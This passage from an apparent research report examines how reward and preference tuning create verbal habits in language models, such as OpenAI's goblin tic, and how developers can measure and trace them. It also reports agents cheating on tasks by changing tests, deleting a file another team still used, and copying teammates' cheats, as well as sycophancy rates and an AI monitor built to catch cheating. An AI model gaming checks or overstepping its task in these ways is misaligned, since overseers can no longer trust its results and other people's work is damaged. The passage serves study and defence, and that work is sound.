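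A reward indifferent to goblins would favour them in about half of the datasets. The figure only counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again, as in the counterfactual tests of reward models, would have tested this. The answer matters for the repair, because a reward that favours playfulness in general will produce some other tic once the goblins are gone.

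OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but when it tracked answers through training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so rewarding a habit in one setting can strengthen it in others.

The habit also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, but given the shares above, removing the setting would cut them by about two-thirds even if the model itself hadn't changed. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a tic, the model writes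 it more often, and developers then use some of those answers as examples for further training.

The search of the fine-tuning data also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it also added an instruction to suppress the habit.

This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o account because OpenAI identified the reward, measured how much it favoured the verbal habit, and tracked the habit's spread to answers the reward had never scored. OpenAI did not say whether the Nerdy reward came from people's comparisons, a model judge or something else. The case therefore shows how rewarding a style can create a verbal habit, but it doesn't show that human raters prefer answers that mention goblins.

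### Verbal habits across many models

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a company's rewards, so they compare what models write. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that asked for a single word, usually eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Word frequency explains little of this agreement, because the most popular answer was also the most frequently used word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories.

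Models also share habits of phrasing. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. It appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in the models' answers as in a collection of human writing, although the people had been answering different prompts. Of 307 uses examined in context, only four were wrong, but 52.8 per cent were unnecessary, usually because nothing in the conversation had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out. Among 33 human uses, 33.3 per cent were unnecessary.

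The choice of human comparison can change the result. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) measured similar constructions in English texts by three Claude models and divided the rate in each genre by the human rate for that genre. The models used the constructions 2.2 times as often as people in speeches but only about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correction for the number of genres tested. In a single count across all genres, the two differences would partly cancel out.

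*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) lacks such matching. It covers 17 models and compares 13 of them with large general collections of human-written text. On average, the 13 models used headings about 169 times as often as the human texts and "delve into" about 37 times as often. They used semicolons at 3 per cent of the human rate and, perhaps surprisingly, em dashes at 18 per cent. But all 15 prompts asked for expository writing on subjects such as remote work or climate change, whereas the human collections contained many kinds of document. Much of the difference may therefore come from genre, as Mahapatra partly acknowledges.

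### How far preference tuning explains them

Preference tuning could cause a verbal habit if raters or reward models favour it. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters do. They first had a pretrained and a fully tuned version of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" about 84 times as often, although the second figure is based on only one or two uses by the pretrained version. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

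Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other had few. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time. They report this as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 usable ratings as independent, although each participant could supply up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between participants and items, gives the same percentage with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split remains possible. When the abstract with more of these words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time.

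Even if the preference is real, it is too small to easily explain the largest changes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred abstract by 2.6, far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". This comparison is rough because the abstracts differed in many words at once, and a reward model may exaggerate what raters prefer.

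Peng and colleagues tested whether five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which has the same content in a different order. Where the context did not require the construction, three preferred "not X, but Y" in 68 to 77 per cent of the comparisons without a tie, a fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred "Y, not X". Two language models acting as judges also leaned towards "not X, but Y", and their preference was no stronger where the context called for it. Training against the three reward models that clearly favoured the construction could therefore spread it to places where it serves no purpose.

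Comparing models before and after tuning gives less consistent results. Mahapatra compared four pairs and found no statistically significant difference between the pretrained and tuned versions. The table shows how often each version used the measured features relative to human text, averaged over the features.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
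| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training is not the cause is firmer than the results support, because the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. Even large differences are hard to establish, since a few features with enormous ratios dominate these averages. The Mistral pair also uses different releases of the model.

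Mahapatra and Juzek and Ward both compare pretrained models with their fully tuned versions, which differ by several stages of training, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of preference tuning. Parikh used published intermediate versions of models from three open training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models' answers furthest towards those of other models, and later stages changed little. Peng and colleagues found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation tended to make "not X, but Y" more common.

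These results suggest that preference tuning isn't the only cause, but they don't rule it out. Supervised fine-tuning data often include answers by models that have already been through preference tuning, so a habit could start in one model's preference tuning and be copied by the next model. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread in a similar way. Some evidence also points to a shared origin across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a study by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages. Tuning on mostly English data could produce this, but so could a tendency to write formally in every language.

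A developer could find out whether preference comparisons are making its model overuse a word by running preference tuning twice from the same fine-tuned model, once with the ordinary comparisons and once with comparisons balanced for that word. If the word becomes more common only in the ordinary run, the comparisons are responsible. If it was already common before either run, the developer should look at the fine-tuning data.

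### Cheating by agents

The term "reward hacking" also covers agents that cheat on tasks, for example by changing a test instead of fixing a program. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which lists cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

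The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
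| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates can help people choose an agent, but they are not evidence about preference tuning itself. Agents learn much of their behaviour from rewards for completing tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat from such rewards without any human preferences. The test also measures finished models, whose developers changed many parts of training at once. A low rate could come from better task rewards, training against cheating or preference data that penalises cheating, and readers cannot tell from the score which of these contributed.

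Cheating also depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. Teams that run groups of agents should remove cheats from the shared record as well as reject them.

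Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy, which is more closely related to preference tuning, and lists a rate of 17.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. This can serve as a baseline for later Gemini models, but we cannot tell where the behaviour came from without a score for the same model before preference tuning.

### Counting habits by user setting

A developer can start by measuring the share of responses that contain each word or short phrase. Counting responses instead of total uses prevents one story that repeats the word "goblin" from looking like a trend. The developer should also keep tracking the features it counted before release, and add constructions such as "not X, but Y".

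The counts need to be separate for each personality, product, language and type of task, and for early and late messages, since behaviour can weaken in long conversations. An overall count can hide a large change in one setting. For example, if a word becomes ten times as common in a setting that produces 2.5 per cent of responses, and stays the same elsewhere, its overall rate rises by only about 23 per cent.

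Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word requires a large sample. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a word, and a developer wants to notice if that share doubles. With 500,000 responses from each release, the expected counts are 50 and 100, a difference of about four standard errors. Four standard errors is a sensible threshold when checking thousands of words, because a threshold of two would set off hundreds of false alarms. For a setting with little traffic, the developer may have to pool several weeks of responses or generate extra ones.

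No keyword reliably identifies sycophancy or cheating, so finding them at scale takes a language model that reads whole conversations or task records. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built such a monitor to find cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Developers need to check for both false alarms and missed cases, and should repeat these checks for each release because a new model may misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect.

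Complaints can reveal habits that nobody thought to count, as happened with GPT-5.1. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 9.1 per cent of them as sycophancy and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. The reports are unverified and come from websites popular with programmers, so these percentages don't show how common each problem is. Such reports are most useful as examples for building a test.

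### Comparing releases

Developers should run each release on the same saved prompts under every setting, sampling several answers to each prompt. They should compare these answers with those of several earlier releases, because if a habit becomes 30 per cent more common with each release, the increase looks small each time, but the habit is 3.7 times as common after five releases.

Developers also need to check live traffic, because saved prompts go out of date, but the mix of settings in live traffic changes. When a setting disappears, as Nerdy did, any habit concentrated there becomes less common overall even if the model is the same. To correct for this, developers can calculate the habit's rate within each remaining setting and combine the rates using the same traffic shares for both releases.

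Not every increase is a fault, and cutting every "not X, but Y" would also remove the ones that correct a real misunderstanding. The developer can compare how often a common construction appears in the model's output and in human writing of the same kind, then ask people to read a sample and judge whether each use helps. Boggia found that a one-line instruction reduced the figure in Italian by between half and nearly three-quarters. Such an instruction is a useful quick fix, but it leaves the tendency in the model.

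### Finding the cause of a habit

OpenAI's goblin audit offers a model for tracing a suspect habit:

1. Take answers written during reinforcement learning and group them by prompt. Within each group, compare the average score from every reward for answers with and without the habit.
2. If one reward favours the habit, run a counterfactual test on it by adding or removing only that feature.
3. Plot the habit's frequency at saved points throughout training, with and without the setting in which the reward applied. The point at which it begins to rise shows which stage to examine.
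4. Search the fine-tuning examples and preference comparisons for the habit and its relatives. Record which model wrote each example, and check whether the preferred answers contain the habit more often than the rejected ones.
5. Correct the reward, remove or rebalance the affected data, and retrain. Read a sample before filtering, so that legitimate frogs survive.
6. Check any model already in training on the same data, and keep affected answers out of the data for the next one.

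Some habits will have no single cause. If a habit is already common after supervised fine-tuning and no reward favours it, changing the preference data is unlikely to remove it. If every reward favours it slightly, the developer has to test the rewards together, as the GPT-4o case suggests.

### When to block a launch

A developer should also set the conditions for blocking a launch in advance. The thresholds below are starting points to adjust for each product.

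| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model endorses false claims or harmful plans more often than the current release, by 3 percentage points or more on saved prompts | Block |
| Users approve of the model more, but independent tests show lower accuracy or more flattery | Block, whatever the A/B result |
| Two or more testers separately report the same odd behaviour | Hold until someone has built a test for it and run it |
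| The developer tested each training change separately but not the combined model | Hold until the combined model has been through every test |
| A harmless word or format more than doubles in any setting | Launch if readers don't mind, but find the cause and keep affected answers out of training data |
| Staff have not rehearsed restoring the previous version | Hold until they have |

The 3-point limit is meaningful only if each release is tested on enough prompts. If about 10 per cent of answers endorse something they shouldn't, 1,000 prompts per release give a margin of error of about 2.6 points on the difference between releases.

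Once the model is cleared for release, the developer should give it to a small share of users first and run the same counts and monitors on their conversations. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, and OpenAI took about another day to withdraw it. A slower release would have exposed fewer people if someone had been measuring flattery as well as user approval.
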